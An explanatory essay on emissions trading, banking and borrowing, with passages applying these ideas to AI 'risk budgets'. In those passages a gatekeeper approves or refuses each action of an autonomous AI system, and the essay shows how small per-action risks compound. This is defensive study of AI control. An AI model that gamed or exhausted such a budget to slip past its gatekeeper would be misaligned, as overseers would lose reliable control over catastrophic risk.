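# Banking, borrowing and trading of emission allowances, and what they suggest for AI risk budgets

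## How a cap with tradable allowances works

In an emissions trading system, or cap-and-trade programme, a government sets a cap on the total amount of a pollutant that a group of sources may emit, divides that total into permits called allowances, and lets the sources buy and sell them. Each allowance usually covers one ton. A source must give up enough allowances to cover its emissions, so if every source complies, total emissions cannot exceed the amount covered by the existing allowances.

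Older pollution rules mostly either required specific equipment at each plant or set the same limit for every plant. Schmalensee and Stavins (2015) recall in *Lessons Learned from Three Decades of Experience with Cap-and-Trade* that tradable rights to pollute were controversial at first, partly because many environmental advocates thought they legitimised the damage. Trading was attractive because avoiding a ton of pollution costs much less at some plants than at others, and trade lets the cheaper reductions happen first. Some AI researchers now propose a similar ceiling for AI systems, which would limit the probability of disaster instead of tons of pollution.

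The classic case is the US Acid Rain Program, which Congress created in 1990 to cut sulphur dioxide, a gas from burning coal that causes acid rain. It took effect in 1995 with 263 generating units at 110 mostly coal-burning plants, according to *Acid Rain Program*, an overview from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which runs it. A second phase in 2000 brought in nearly every fossil-fuel power plant in the continental United States, about 3,200 units by Schmalensee and Stavins's count; EPA (2015) gives 3,572 for 2008. Plants could save unused allowances for any later year but could not use a later year's allowances early.

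The EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS) started in 2005 and mainly covers carbon dioxide. It began with power generation and energy-intensive industry. According to the European Commission's *The EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS)*, it added aviation in 2012 and shipping in 2024. *The EU Emissions Trading System*, a page from Ireland's Environmental Protection Agency, gives the number of installations as more than 11,000. The system runs in trading periods of several years. Companies could not carry allowances from the first period (2005–2007) into the second, but they could carry them over from the second period onward.

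### The life of an allowance

Congress set the cap for the second phase of the Acid Rain Program in law at 8.95 million allowances a year. The EU's cap instead falls every year by a percentage of a fixed base, the average number of allowances issued per year in 2008–2012. The European Commission gives that percentage as 1.74 until 2020 and 2.2 from 2021. It is now 4.3 and will rise to 4.4 in 2028, according to Mondaq's *EU ETS Review*. Because the base never changes, the cap falls in a straight line, and at the current rate it would reach zero around 2040. In July 2026 the Commission proposed a slower decline after 2030, which the European Parliament and the Council have yet to negotiate, so companies do not know how many allowances will be issued in 2035.

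The government then distributes the allowances. The United States gave nearly all of them away, mainly in proportion to the fuel each plant had burned in 1985–1987. EPA held back about 2.8% each year for an auction and returned the proceeds to the plants. Schmalensee and Stavins point out that free allocation won political support for the programme. The EU also began by giving almost all allowances away, but its rules for 2021–2030 put 57% up for auction, according to Agora Energiewende, a German think tank. An allowance can be traded many times. Under EPA's rules, anyone may buy one in the American programme, including members of the general public, and the agency records each transfer without having to approve it beforehand.

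Most American plants measure their sulphur dioxide emissions continuously and report hourly figures to EPA every quarter, with set procedures for filling in missing hours. The EU relies more on paperwork. The European Commission's *Explore the basics of the EU ETS* describes an annual cycle in which an operator needs an approved monitoring plan before the year begins. After the year ends, the operator writes an emissions report, has an accredited verifier check it, and submits it by 31 March. Every later step in the cycle depends on this count, because an allowance has a definite value only if reported emissions match actual emissions.

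Operators then surrender allowances, which means handing over enough to cover their measured emissions. EU operators have until 30 September. American plants have 60 days after the end of the year to buy any allowances they lack, after which EPA moves one allowance per ton emitted into a permanent retirement account. According to EPA's *Acid Rain Program Annual Reconciliation Fact Sheet*, allowances left in the plant's own account stay valid for any future year.

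A plant that emits more than its allowances cover pays a penalty. In the United States the law set it at $2,000 per excess ton, and inflation had raised it to $3,152 by 2006. The EU charges €100 per tonne, also indexed to inflation, and publishes the names of offenders. In both systems the plant still owes the missing allowances after it has paid, as the Irish EPA warns operators. This remaining debt protects the cap more than the fine does, because if paying €100 per tonne cancelled the debt, a company could emit as many extra tonnes as it liked at that price, and the cap would be no more than a tax. Schmalensee and Stavins report nearly 100% compliance in the American programme, which they attribute to accurate monitoring and the size of the penalty.

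### One plant over two years

Suppose a plant receives 100 allowances a year and emits 90 tons in the first year and 110 in the second. Its allowances match its emissions over the two years, but it has to settle its account every year, so it has ten allowances too many in the first year and ten too few in the second. The rules may let it cover the shortfall by banking, borrowing or trading allowances.

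*Trading* means that one source sells allowances to another. *Banking* means saving an unused allowance for a later period, and the stock of saved allowances is called the bank. *Borrowing* means using a future period's allowance to cover current emissions.

| | Year 1: emits 90 | Year 2: emits 110 | Left for year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trading | Sells 10 | Buys 10 | 100 |
| Banking | Saves 10 | Uses the 10 it saved | 100 |
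| Borrowing | Sells 10 | Uses 10 from year 3 | 90 |

Trading leaves each year's total at the cap, because another plant emits ten more tons in the first year and a seller emits ten fewer in the second. Banking shifts ten tons from the first year to the second. Borrowing brings ten tons forward from the third year. The plant promises to make do with 90 allowances that year, but it may not keep the promise. ICAP's *Banking and Borrowing* (2023), a brief from an international forum of governments on emissions trading, warns that the least solvent companies are likely to want to borrow most, and that companies in debt have a reason to lobby for weaker targets. Most established systems allow banking, and most forbid or tightly restrict borrowing. One simple restriction is to give each allowance a vintage, the first year in which it may be used.

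Suppose the rules allow no banking, borrowing or trading. The ten spare allowances expire, and the plant has to cut its second-year emissions to 100 tons. It then emits 190 tons over the two years instead of 200. So in this example flexibility increases emissions, because it lets companies use allowances that would otherwise expire. The usual reply is that a government can set a lower cap when compliance is cheaper, but this offsets the increase only if the government actually lowers the cap.

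The length of the compliance period, the interval after which a plant must settle its account, also affects how much it can bank and borrow. ICAP gives one to three years as the typical range. Within a period, a plant can emit whenever it likes, which amounts to unlimited banking and borrowing. If our plant settled every two years, it would owe 200 allowances and hold 200, and it would not need permission to bank or borrow. A regulator that bans borrowing but sets a three-year period therefore still allows quite a lot of borrowing within each period.

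### Where and when the harm falls

So far one ton has been as good as another. For carbon dioxide this is nearly true. The gas mixes through the whole atmosphere and much of it stays there for a very long time, so the warming depends mostly on the accumulated total. A tonne from a Polish power station this year and a tonne from a Spanish cement works in three years' time do almost the same damage. (Almost, because earlier emissions also bring earlier warming.)

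Sulphur dioxide, by contrast, comes down within days, as acid rain or fine particles, on whatever lies downwind. Most of the Acid Rain Program's benefit turned out to be better health from cleaner local air, and less came from the lakes and forests that Congress had in mind. For nitrogen oxides, the time of year also matters, because they form ground-level ozone, the main ingredient of smog, in sunlight. Several American programmes therefore count only the nitrogen oxides that plants emit in the ozone season, which EPA (2020) gives as 1 May to 30 September. Clean air in one summer does not help people with asthma the following summer.

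This difference determines how freely firms can exchange allowances. If only the accumulated total matters, a swap between two plants or two years leaves the harm roughly unchanged, and the regulator can permit it one for one. If place matters, trading can move the harm onto other people, and if timing matters, banking can concentrate emissions in a season when they do more harm.

Regulators have adapted their rules accordingly, though never completely. The Los Angeles market, which opened in 1993, barred upwind plants from buying allowances from downwind ones and did not allow banking. Schmalensee and Stavins (2017), in *The design of environmental markets*, write that a full solution would require a table of how much a ton from each source adds to pollution at each affected place. The regulator would use this table to derive trading ratios. If a ton from plant A does twice the damage of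 a ton from plant B, A must give up two of B's allowances for each ton it emits. They think such ratios would have been very hard to set in practice for sulphur dioxide, especially with politicians involved.

The Acid Rain Program used no trading ratios, so plants could trade allowances ton for ton across the country. A separate part of the Clean Air Act protected local areas by barring plants from emitting at levels that broke federal or state public health limits, however many allowances they held. No significant "hot spots" of concentrated emissions appeared, although critics had feared them.

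### From tons to risk

A comparable accounting problem arises for AI systems that act on their own. One proposal is a gatekeeper, a trusted check that approves or refuses each action the system proposes. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, centred a programme at ARIA, a British research funding agency, on a version of this idea. His gatekeeper would have to prove that an AI system meets a specification, for instance an upper bound on the probability that its actions have significantly unsafe consequences. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) lists such a bound as one possible form of safety guarantee, and *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) studies how to estimate the probability of harm from a single proposed action. In the second version of *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann judges timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before, and the programme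 has moved money into tools for mathematical verification.

The accounting problem remains for anyone who approves actions one at a time. Suppose a gatekeeper approves 1,000 actions, each with an independent one-in-100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. Each looks safe enough. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) gives the standard formula for the chance of at least one harmful action in T steps, where h is the chance at each step:

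1 − (1 − h)^T

With h = 0.00001, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 1% over T = 1,000 actions, about 9.5% over 10,000 and 63% over 100,000. By that point, the gatekeeper has accepted a better-than-even chance of catastrophe while applying the same strict standard to every action. *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) shows more generally that if the chance of a violation never falls below some fixed positive level, the chance of at least one violation approaches certainty as safety-critical opportunities accumulate. It also points out that steps that are each permissible can add up to a result that no one would have permitted.

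A risk budget caps total risk. Whoever sets it chooses, for example, a 1% chance of catastrophe for the year, and the gatekeeper subtracts the estimated risk of each action it approves. That budget covers 1,000 actions with a risk of one in 100,000 each, or 100 actions with a risk of one in 10,000 each. Adding the risks errs slightly on the safe side, because the chance of at least one catastrophe is 0.995% in both cases if the actions are independent. Even if they are not independent, the sum is an upper limit as long as each estimate is correct given what has already happened. *The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi and Bindschaedler, 2026) proposes a similar running account, but in units of potential loss instead of probability.

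*CENTRY* (2026) includes the simplest way to divide a risk budget, which is to split the permitted probability of failure evenly over all future steps and over three components of risk. If the permitted probability is 1% over 1,000 steps, each component gets one in 300,000 per step. According to the paper, an even split is easy to implement but not necessarily efficient. A harmless step leaves its share unused, like the plant whose ten spare allowances expire, and a valuable step that needs slightly more risk cannot use that share.

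An AI system with a risk budget raises the same three options as the plant. Suppose its budget is 1% a year, and it uses 0.9% this year and would use 1.1% next year if allowed. The developer or a regulator must decide whether it may pass the spare 0.1% to another system, save it, or, if it has already passed it on, borrow from the year after. They could also let the spare 0.1% lapse, which would lower total risk, just as the plant emitted 190 tons instead of 200.

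Power plants settle their allowances after they emit, and AI risk budgets have no good counterpart to this. A plant measures its emissions and then surrenders allowances, and if it has emitted too much, it can make up the difference later. A gatekeeper has to deduct an action's estimated risk from the budget before the action happens, and no instrument can measure afterwards how much risk there really was. If the action causes a catastrophe, deducting more from next year's budget can't make up for it.

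It is also unclear which pollutant AI risk resembles. In the example of the 1,000 actions, it makes no difference which system acts or in which month, so the risk is like carbon dioxide. But if many agents respond to the same false alarm on the same afternoon, their losses arrive together, and the risk is more like summer ozone, where the harm depends on when the emissions occur.

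## Trading between polluters, with lower costs and relocated harm

The savings from trading depend on the marginal abatement cost, which is the cost of removing one more ton of emissions. This cost usually rises as a plant cleans up, because the plant takes the cheap steps first.

Suppose two plants each emit 100 tons and the government caps their combined emissions at 100 tons, so together they must cut 100. At the plant where cuts are cheaper, the marginal cost after cutting *a* tons is *a*, so the tenth ton costs about 10 and the fiftieth about 50. At the other plant, the marginal cost is 3*a*, so the fiftieth ton costs about 150. The total cost of cutting *a* tons is therefore *a*²/2 at the cheaper plant and 3*a*²/2 at the more expensive one.

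If each plant gets 50 allowances and cannot trade, each has to cut 50 tons. The cheap plant spends 1,250 and the expensive one 3,750, which makes 5,000. But the expensive plant has just paid 150 to remove a ton that the cheap plant could have removed for 50. If they can trade, the cheap plant can cut an extra ton and sell the spare allowance for, say, 100, and both come out ahead. Such deals remain worthwhile until the two marginal costs are equal, which happens when the cheap plant has cut 75 tons and the expensive plant 25. Each then has a marginal cost of 75, and that is also the price of an allowance. The cuts now cost 3,750 in total, a quarter less than before, and the government did not need to know either plant's costs to get there. (Two plants would really haggle over the price, so think of each as standing for many plants of its type.)

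The economist David Montgomery showed in 1972 that, under ideal conditions, the initial allocation of allowances does not affect the final pattern of emissions. In the example, if the government gave all 100 allowances to the cheap plant, that plant would still cut 75 tons, because it could sell each allowance it didn't use at a price of 75. If the expensive plant got all 100 instead, it would sell 25 and still cut 25 tons. The allocation affects which plant ends up richer, but not how much each one emits. Schmalensee and Stavins point out in *The SO2 Allowance Trading System* (2012) that Congress could therefore hand out sulphur dioxide allowances to win votes without making the programme dirtier or more expensive.

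The ideal conditions are that every plant minimises its costs, no plant is big enough to move the price, and trading is free. If a broker takes 20 on every allowance sold, the starting allocation does affect who pollutes. When the plants start with 50 allowances each, trade now stops once the cheap plant has cut 70 tons. When the expensive plant starts with all 100, trade stops once the cheap plant has cut 80.

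Montgomery's result is less welcome to a regulator who wants to protect a particular place. In 1999 eleven northeastern states and the District of Columbia opened a market for nitrogen oxide allowances and divided it into an upwind and a downwind zone. Upwind states received fewer allowances relative to their 1990 emissions, presumably so that they would make deeper cuts. But sources could trade one for one between the zones, and Schmalensee and Stavins report that both zones made similar reductions.

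### When a ton does more harm in one place

Now suppose that a ton from the cheap plant does 30 worth of harm and a ton from the expensive plant does 90, perhaps because the expensive plant is upwind of a city. Trade moves 25 tons of emissions from the cheap plant to the expensive one, where each ton does 60 more harm. Total emissions stay the same, but damage rises by 1,500, which is more than the 1,250 that trade saves.

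| | Cheap plant cuts | Expensive plant cuts | Cost of cuts | Damage | Cost plus damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal cuts | 50 | 50 | 5,000 | 6,000 | 11,000 |
| One-for-one trade | 75 | 25 | 3,750 | 7,500 | 11,250 |
| Best split of 100 tons | 60 | 40 | 4,200 | 6,600 | 10,800 |

A trading ratio of three to one, matching the harm per ton, would prevent this loss. The expensive plant would have to buy three of the cheap plant's allowances for each extra ton it emits. Starting from equal cuts, emitting one more ton would save the expensive plant 150. But the three allowances would cost it at least 150, because the cheap plant would have to spend at least 50 to remove each ton it could no longer emit. Neither plant would gain from trading, so they would keep their equal cuts and damage would stay at 6,000.

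The ratio still allows trades that lower costs. Suppose the government had instead given 20 allowances to the cheap plant and 80 to the expensive one. The damage would be 7,800 and the cuts would cost 3,800. Under the ratio, the expensive plant can emit one ton less and sell the cheap plant the right to emit three tons more. They trade until each emits 65 tons. The cuts then cost only 2,450 and the damage is still 7,800, but total emissions rise from 100 tons to 130. A regulator who uses ratios caps harm and has to let total emissions vary. The initial allocation also matters again, because an allowance at one plant now represents more harm than an allowance at the other.

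A ratio also doesn't always give the best result. Starting from equal cuts, moving the first ton of emissions to the expensive plant saves about 100 and adds 60 of harm, so some trade is worthwhile. The table's last row shows the best split, which moves ten tons. The three-to-one ratio blocks this because it holds damage constant, even where a little more damage would save a lot of money. A fee of 60, equal to the extra harm, on each allowance that moves from the cheap plant to the expensive one would allow those ten tons and no more.

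Setting ratios and fees requires knowing how much harm a ton does in each place, but the one-way rule in the Los Angeles market required knowing only the direction of the prevailing wind. Schmalensee and Stavins report that no hot spots appeared there and that emissions were about 20% lower than at plants under comparable conventional rules.

### Evidence from the Acid Rain Program

Any estimate of what trading saved depends on what the government would have done instead. Schmalensee and Stavins give estimates from 15% to 90%, depending on the study and the conventional rules it used for comparison. The magazine Choices (2005) puts the saving at up to $1 billion a year, or 30–50%, compared with alternatives that Congress had considered in earlier years.

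Schmalensee and Stavins report that marginal costs varied significantly between plants in the programme's first two years, although in theory trade continues until these costs are equal. They list several possible reasons, including that companies knew little about marginal costs and that state regulators distorted the companies' choices.

Chan, Chupp and colleagues (2017), in *The impact of trading on the costs and benefits of the Acid Rain Program*, estimated from plants' choices of coal and equipment that managers in 2002 treated a ton of sulphur dioxide as if it cost them about $164. Allowances then sold for between $150 and $200, so most managers seem to have taken the price into account. But 14 units had installed scrubbers since 1995 to strip sulphur dioxide out of the flue gas. These cost between $247 and $1,702 per ton removed, while an allowance cost about $160.

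The argument over where emissions would go began before the programme. An early version of the bill would have split the country into two trading regions, roughly along the Mississippi, to prevent large shifts in emissions. Congress dropped the idea to get a bigger market. New York feared that its power companies would sell allowances to Midwestern plants whose pollution blew over the state. Its attorney general sued EPA in 1993 to restrict sales, and in 1998 the state announced that the Long Island Lighting Company would not sell allowances for use in 15 states thought to cause New York's acid rain.

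Burtraw and Mansur (1999), in *The Effects of Trading and Banking in the SO2 Allowance Market*, tested this fear with a computer model. They compared the cheapest pattern of cuts under trading with a scenario without trading, for 1995 and 2005. In the model, trading raised emissions in the Midwest, as New York expected, but lowered them in the East and Northeast, where more people live, and slightly less sulphur fell even on New York State.

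Chan and colleagues made two comparisons for 2002. First, they estimated what would have happened if 761 older coal-fired units had all faced the same limit on emissions per unit of fuel, set so that total emissions stayed the same. Second, they compared measured emissions from every unit in the programme with a no-trade scenario, in which each unit emits exactly its own allocation plus whatever it withdrew from its saved allowances that year. Total emissions are about 10.2 million tons with or without trading, so any difference in health effects comes from where the emissions occur.

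| Study | What trading is compared with | Saving in compliance costs | Effect of trading on health damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burtraw and Mansur, 1995 | No trading (modelled) | $97 million (13%) | about $570 million lower |
| Burtraw and Mansur, 2005 | No trading (modelled) | $531 million (37%) | about $125 million lower |
| Chan and colleagues, 761 units, 2002 | One emission rate for all | $200 million (about 20%) | $170 million lower |
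| Chan and colleagues, all units, 2002 | Each unit emits its own allocation | Not estimated | $2.1 billion higher |

The $2.1 billion, in 1995 dollars like Chan and colleagues' other figures, is 1.8% of the programme's remaining health damage. It corresponds to 386 more deaths in a year, which they value at $6 million each. Trading increases the damage in every version they tried. The increase falls to $750 million if each death is valued at $2 million, and rises to $3.4 billion if the link between fine particles and mortality is assumed to be stronger.

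The cause is the correlation in the two-plant example. Low-sulphur coal comes mostly from the West, so cutting emissions is cheap there, and relatively few people live downwind. In the East, cuts are more expensive because the coal has to travel a long way, and many more people breathe the air. Western plants therefore sold allowances and eastern ones bought them. Economists had anticipated this problem. Chan and colleagues cite work from 1986 and 1996 showing that a market may do no better than conventional rules if pollution does most harm where abatement is expensive. They conclude that trading ratios should reflect such differences.

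Chan and colleagues warn against subtracting the $200 million saving from the $2.1 billion in damage to judge whether trading did more harm than good, because the saving covers only 761 units and the damage covers all units. The uniform limit is also a misleading benchmark for health. Those 761 units emitted about 7 million tons in 2002 on an allocation of about 5 million, and they covered two-thirds of the gap by buying allowances from other units. A uniform limit that lets them emit the same 7 million tons already includes the pollution that trading shifted to them, so this comparison unsurprisingly shows almost no difference in health damage (0.18%).

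The no-trade scenario has its own weakness, because it assumes that plants would have used their whole allocation, including newer plants that older rules already forced to be clean. In 2002 those 237 units emitted 2.3 million tons and received 2.7 million allowances. They probably wouldn't have polluted more just to use up the difference. Without a buyer, many of the spare allowances would have gone unused or into the bank. Total emissions that year would then have been lower without trading, and trading may have done more damage than the $2.1 billion estimate. Chan and colleagues make a similar point about southern California, where state limits would have kept plants below their allocations.

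Burtraw and Mansur found the opposite because they calculated the cheapest pattern of trades, which they acknowledge differed from the actual trades and emissions of 1995. They expected competition to bring the two closer together. Chan and colleagues used emissions that plants had measured, so their study is the better guide to what happened in 2002. They found that allowances had mostly moved east across the Mississippi, and the boundary that Congress rejected would have blocked those transfers.

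This is consistent with the finding that the programme created no significant hot spots. The cap was halving total emissions from their 1980 level, so a place could lose out from trading and still have cleaner air than before. The added harm was also spread thinly, so a search for hot spots alone would miss it. Chan and colleagues estimate an increase of 1–5% in most of the affected counties, and 5–10% in most of Maryland and parts of Pennsylvania and Virginia. Fewer than ten counties, in and around Pittsburgh, Washington and Baltimore, suffered more than $50 million of extra damage each.

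### When the regulator cannot measure emissions

Small polluters often cannot afford the continuous monitors that large power stations use, so their regulator has to estimate their emissions, as an AI gatekeeper has to estimate risk.

Montero (2004), in *Pollution Markets with Imperfectly Observed Emissions*, asked whether trading still works when the regulator can observe only part of what determines emissions. He took the problem from Santiago, Chile, where about 600 stationary sources, such as industrial boilers and ovens, trade permits for particulates. Inspectors check the equipment and fuel once a year to learn how much a source emits per unit of output, but they cannot tell how many hours it runs. So the city multiplies the emission rate by the source's maximum possible output, and the owner needs permits for that amount.

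Suppose two boilers each emit 1 kg an hour and the city counts both as running 5,000 hours a year. In fact one runs for 1,000 hours and the other for 4,000. If a fixed standard makes both halve their emission rate, actual emissions are 500 + 2,000 = 2,500 kg. The city could instead issue 5,000 kg of permits, which is equally strict on paper. If cleaning is cheaper at the little-used boiler, that boiler might cut its rate by 80% and the busy one by 20%. Together they still need 5,000 kg of permits, but actual emissions are 200 + 3,200 = 3,400 kg, or 36% more than under the standard. If cleaning is cheaper at the busy boiler and the cuts are reversed, actual emissions are only 1,600 kg.

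Montero's model generalises this. Each firm has its own cost of production and its own cost of cleaning, and the regulator sees neither. He compares the best possible permit market with the best possible uniform standard. Permits never cost firms more overall, because if identical cuts were the cheapest solution, firms would trade until they reached them. Emissions can go either way. In the simplest case, where cleaning does not affect the cost of running, his formula for the net advantage of permits reduces to

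s²/(2k) + hρsu/(ck)

Here s and u are the standard deviations of cleaning costs and production costs across firms, k and c are the rates at which the marginal costs of cleaning and production rise, h is the harm per unit of pollution, and ρ is the correlation between a firm's two costs. The first term is the money saved, which is never negative. The second is the change in harm, which counts against permits when ρ is negative. In that case, firms that are cheap to run, and so run a lot, tend to have high cleaning costs, like the busy boiler that cut its rate by only 20%. The saving grows with the square of s, so permits do well when cleaning costs differ greatly between firms, but the extra harm can outweigh the saving when they differ little.

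Permits can also raise emissions if cutting pollution raises a firm's running costs. The firms that clean most then produce less, and a larger share of output comes from dirtier firms. A uniform standard largely avoids this, because all firms install similar equipment. Montero proves that a standard can beat permits only if at least one of these two conditions holds, though neither guarantees it. In his numerical examples, permits do 33% better than the standard in a favourable case, and the standard does about 8% better than permits in an unfavourable one.

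Santiago's diesel buses seem to meet both conditions. They produced almost 40% of the city's particulates, and the main way to clean them up was to switch to natural gas. Older buses that ran less were more likely to switch, and buses that switched were likely to run less afterwards. Montero would therefore let buses into the permit market only if they also had to meet their own emission standard.

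He studied such combinations more generally, with firms free to trade as long as each meets a minimum standard. The best combination almost always includes permits, and in many cases it includes no standard. The standard is therefore a supplement, worth adding when trade is likely to go in a bad direction. Montero suggests the same remedy where the regulator can measure emissions but not the harm they do in each place. Sources could trade freely, but none could emit more than a fixed limit. The Acid Rain Program's local air quality limits worked in much the same way. They may have helped to prevent hot spots, but they did not stop trading from moving pollution east.

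## The theory of saving and borrowing allowances

Plants trade allowances until removing the last ton costs the same at each of them. Saving and borrowing allowances similarly equalize the cost of the last ton across years, but after discounting, which means converting future money into today's money at the interest rate. At an interest rate of 10%, a bill of 105 due next year is cheaper than a bill of 100 due today, because the firm can cover it by setting aside about 95 now.

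Suppose an allowance costs 20 today and firms expect it to cost 30 next year. Anyone who buys one and holds it expects to earn 50%, when other investments pay 10%. So firms clean up more and save allowances, which raises today's price and, by adding to next year's supply, lowers the price they expect then. This goes on until the expected rise is down to 10%. If they expected a rise of only 5%, holders would sell, until either the expected rise was back at 10% or nobody had any saved allowances left. With P(t) for this year's price, E[P(t+1)] for the price firms expect next year and r for the return they require, the rule is

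P(t) ≥ E[P(t+1)] / (1 + r)

and the two sides are equal whenever firms carry a bank into next year. Economists call this Hotelling's rule, after Harold Hotelling, who derived it in 1931 for mines. Ore in the ground and allowances in an account both pay nothing while they wait, so people keep them only if they expect the price to rise.

The inequality covers the case where the bank is empty and the rules ban borrowing. Firms may then expect the price to rise by 3%, stay flat or halve, because they can't use next year's allowances now, as they would like to. They can never expect a rise of more than r, because anyone can buy allowances and hold them.

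The rule is about expected prices, so a sudden crash does not refute it. It is hard to test because nobody can directly observe the required return, which also includes some compensation for the risk of a crash. Ellerman and Montero (2007), in *The efficiency and robustness of allowance banking in the US Acid Rain Program*, judged the saving of allowances in that programme's first eight years reasonably efficient.

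### A two-year example

In a simple example, an industry would emit 100 tons a year without controls. Its marginal cost of abatement in each year equals the number of tons it abates, so abating *a* tons costs *a*²/2. The interest rate is 10%, and the government issues 80 allowances in the first year and 40 in the second.

Without banking, the industry abates 20 tons in the first year and 60 in the second, and the allowance price rises from 20 to 60. The cuts cost 200 in the first year and 1,800 in the second, with a combined present value of about 1,836.

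With banking, firms still have to abate 80 tons over the two years, but the second year's price must be 1.1 times the first year's. Since price equals tons abated, *a* + 1.1*a* = 80, where *a* is the first year's abatement, so they abate 38.1 tons and then 41.9. They emit 61.9 tons in the first year and save the other 18.1 allowances. The discounted cost falls to about 1,524, which is 17% less than without banking.

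If the allowances are reversed, with 40 in the first year and 80 in the second, the total is still 120 and the costs are the same, so firms still want to abate 38.1 tons in the first year and 41.9 in the second. To emit 61.9 tons in the first year, they have to borrow 21.9 allowances. If the rules forbid borrowing, the price starts at 60 and falls to 20.

Firms borrow even if the government issues 60 allowances each year. Cutting the fortieth ton costs about 40 in either year, but 40 next year is worth only about 36 today. Firms therefore put off 1.9 tons of cuts, which saves them very little.

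| Allowances issued | Tons abated without saving or borrowing | Discounted cost | What firms do if free to choose | Discounted cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80, then 40 | 20, then 60 | 1,836 | Save 18.1 | 1,524 |
| 40, then 80 | 60, then 20 | 1,982 | Borrow 21.9 | 1,524 |
| 60, then 60 | 40, then 40 | 1,527 | Borrow 1.9 | 1,524 |

In *A Model of Intertemporal Emission Trading, Banking, and Borrowing*, Rubin (1996) proved the general version for a programme of fixed length in which firms know all future costs. If firms can borrow allowances and repay them by the end, the allowance price rises at the rate of interest throughout, and the market meets the total emissions limit at the lowest discounted cost. If a ban on borrowing constrains them, the price rises more slowly.

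Rubin could still call the market efficient under such a ban because he compared it with a planner who also cannot use allowances before the government issues them. In *The Dynamics of Pollution Permits*, a survey of this literature, Hasegawa and Salant (2015) question that comparison because the government chooses when to issue allowances. In the 40-then-80 case, a ban on borrowing costs firms 458. The government could avoid this cost without changing total emissions by issuing at least 62 of the 120 allowances in the first year.

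The example also treats each year's abatement as a separate expense, whereas a scrubber bought this year keeps working next year. Slechten (2013), in *Intertemporal links in cap-and-trade schemes*, shows that this changes the condition for lowest cost. Some plants would invest in the first year only because they face a tight limit in the second. Letting them meet that limit by moving allowances between years can therefore reduce early investment.

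### How a bank builds up and runs out

The price-growth rule determines how fast the price rises, but not where it starts or when the bank runs out. *The Economics of Pollution Permit Banking in the Context of Title IV* (Schennach, 1998) works out both for a programme like the Acid Rain Program, with a generous first phase and a permanently tighter second one.

Suppose the government in our example issues 80 allowances a year for five years and 40 a year after that. Without banking, the price would jump from 20 to 60 in year six. Firms that expect this save allowances in the early years to use later. Once the banked allowances run out, firms have only the 40 issued each year, at a price of 60.

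Schennach determines the path with two conditions. The price must reach its final level without a jump, because firms that expected a jump would keep their allowances to profit from it. By the time the bank is empty, firms must also have used exactly as many allowances as the government has issued. Only one starting price and one end date satisfy both conditions. In the example, the price starts at 25.1, rises by 10% a year to 59.2 in year ten, and then stays at 60. The bank peaks at about 53 allowances at the end of year five.

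So emissions can exceed the number of new allowances for years without anyone breaking the rules. In year six the industry emits almost 60 tons, although the government issues only 40 allowances. Firms build up a large bank of allowances whenever they expect costs to rise enough, so a large bank just before a cap tightens isn't evidence that the cap was too loose.

The bank in Schennach's model always runs out. Once the cap has tightened, costs no longer rise as fast as interest, so a firm gains more by using an allowance soon than by saving it for the distant future. She also found that the exact schedule within the first phase makes no difference, provided firms always have enough allowances. In the example, the government issues 200 more allowances over five years than it would have at the later rate, and it could issue them in almost any order.

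Hasegawa and Salant object that Schennach's model requires firms to hold enough allowances at every moment, although real programmes settle accounts once a year or less often. In her model, the price is flat after the bank runs out. But a firm that owes nothing until the end of the year would not buy allowances in March if they cost the same in December, because it could earn interest on the money by waiting.

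### When early emissions do more harm

So far the aim has been to meet a fixed total of emissions as cheaply as possible, regardless of when the harm occurs. Kling and Rubin (1997), in *Bankable permits for the control of environmental pollution*, included the harm in their analysis and found that in many cases firms free to move emissions between years pollute too much early on and too little later.

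Suppose each ton in the example does 40 worth of harm in the year it is emitted. The best policy is then to abate 40 tons each year, because removing the last ton costs as much as the harm it would do. The government issues 60 allowances a year, which matches this policy. But firms borrow 1.9 allowances, which saves them 3.5. The 1.9 tons do 76 worth of harm this year instead of next year, which raises the discounted harm by 6.9, about twice what the firms save.

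Saving has the opposite effect. When the government issues 80 allowances and then 40, firms that save allowances postpone 18.1 tons of emissions. This lowers the discounted harm by 66, in addition to the firms' own gain of 312.

Kling and Rubin's remedy, modified banking, is to make allowances earn interest. A firm that saves one allowance gets 1.1 back next year, and a firm that borrows one owes 1.1. Saved allowances grow in number by 10% a year, so firms will hold them even if the price doesn't rise. With 60 allowances a year, nobody borrows and firms abate 40 tons each year. Hasegawa and Salant note that this gives the right result only if the government issues the right number of allowances and the harm from each additional ton is constant, both within a year and from one year to the next.

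A trading ratio between years, like one between places, means the government no longer fixes the total number of tons. If it issues 80 allowances one year and 40 the next, firms save 19, which grow to 21, and total emissions are 121.9 tons instead of 120. If it issues 40 and then 80, firms borrow and repay with interest, and total emissions are 118.1 tons.

For a gas that stays in the air, the right ratio depends on how its harm builds up. In *Intertemporal permit trading for the control of greenhouse gas emissions*, Leiby and Rubin (2001) divide the harm a ton in the air does this year by the discounted harm it will do from now on, then subtract the rate at which the gas decays. The result is the rate at which saved allowances should grow.

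The reasoning is that delaying a ton by a year avoids one year of the harm it would have done. If a ton in the air does the same harm every year forever, the formula gives a rate equal to the interest rate, as for Kling and Rubin's pollutant. If interest is 5% and the yearly harm grows by 3%, the rate is about 2%. If the harm grows as fast as interest, one-for-one exchange is right. The one-for-one rule in existing carbon markets is therefore a reasonable approximation if most of the harm from today's emissions comes late. Otherwise, it is too generous to borrowers.

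Leiby and Rubin concede that to set such a ratio, a regulator has to know the harm from an additional ton and how that harm changes over time, both at the best level of emissions, so it also has to know firms' costs. They add that a regulator might prefer simply to issue the best number of allowances each year and forbid saving and borrowing. Kuusela and Lintunen (2020), in *A Cap-and-Trade Commitment Policy with Allowance Banking*, observe that real programmes do not explicitly use such ratios.

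### Saving allowances or paying a tax

In practice, firms do not know their future costs, and the government knows even less when it sets the rules. A fixed yearly cap holds emissions steady but lets the price vary, while a tax per ton fixes the price but lets emissions vary. Banking falls somewhere between the two, since firms can save allowances in years when cutting emissions is cheap and use them in years when it is expensive.

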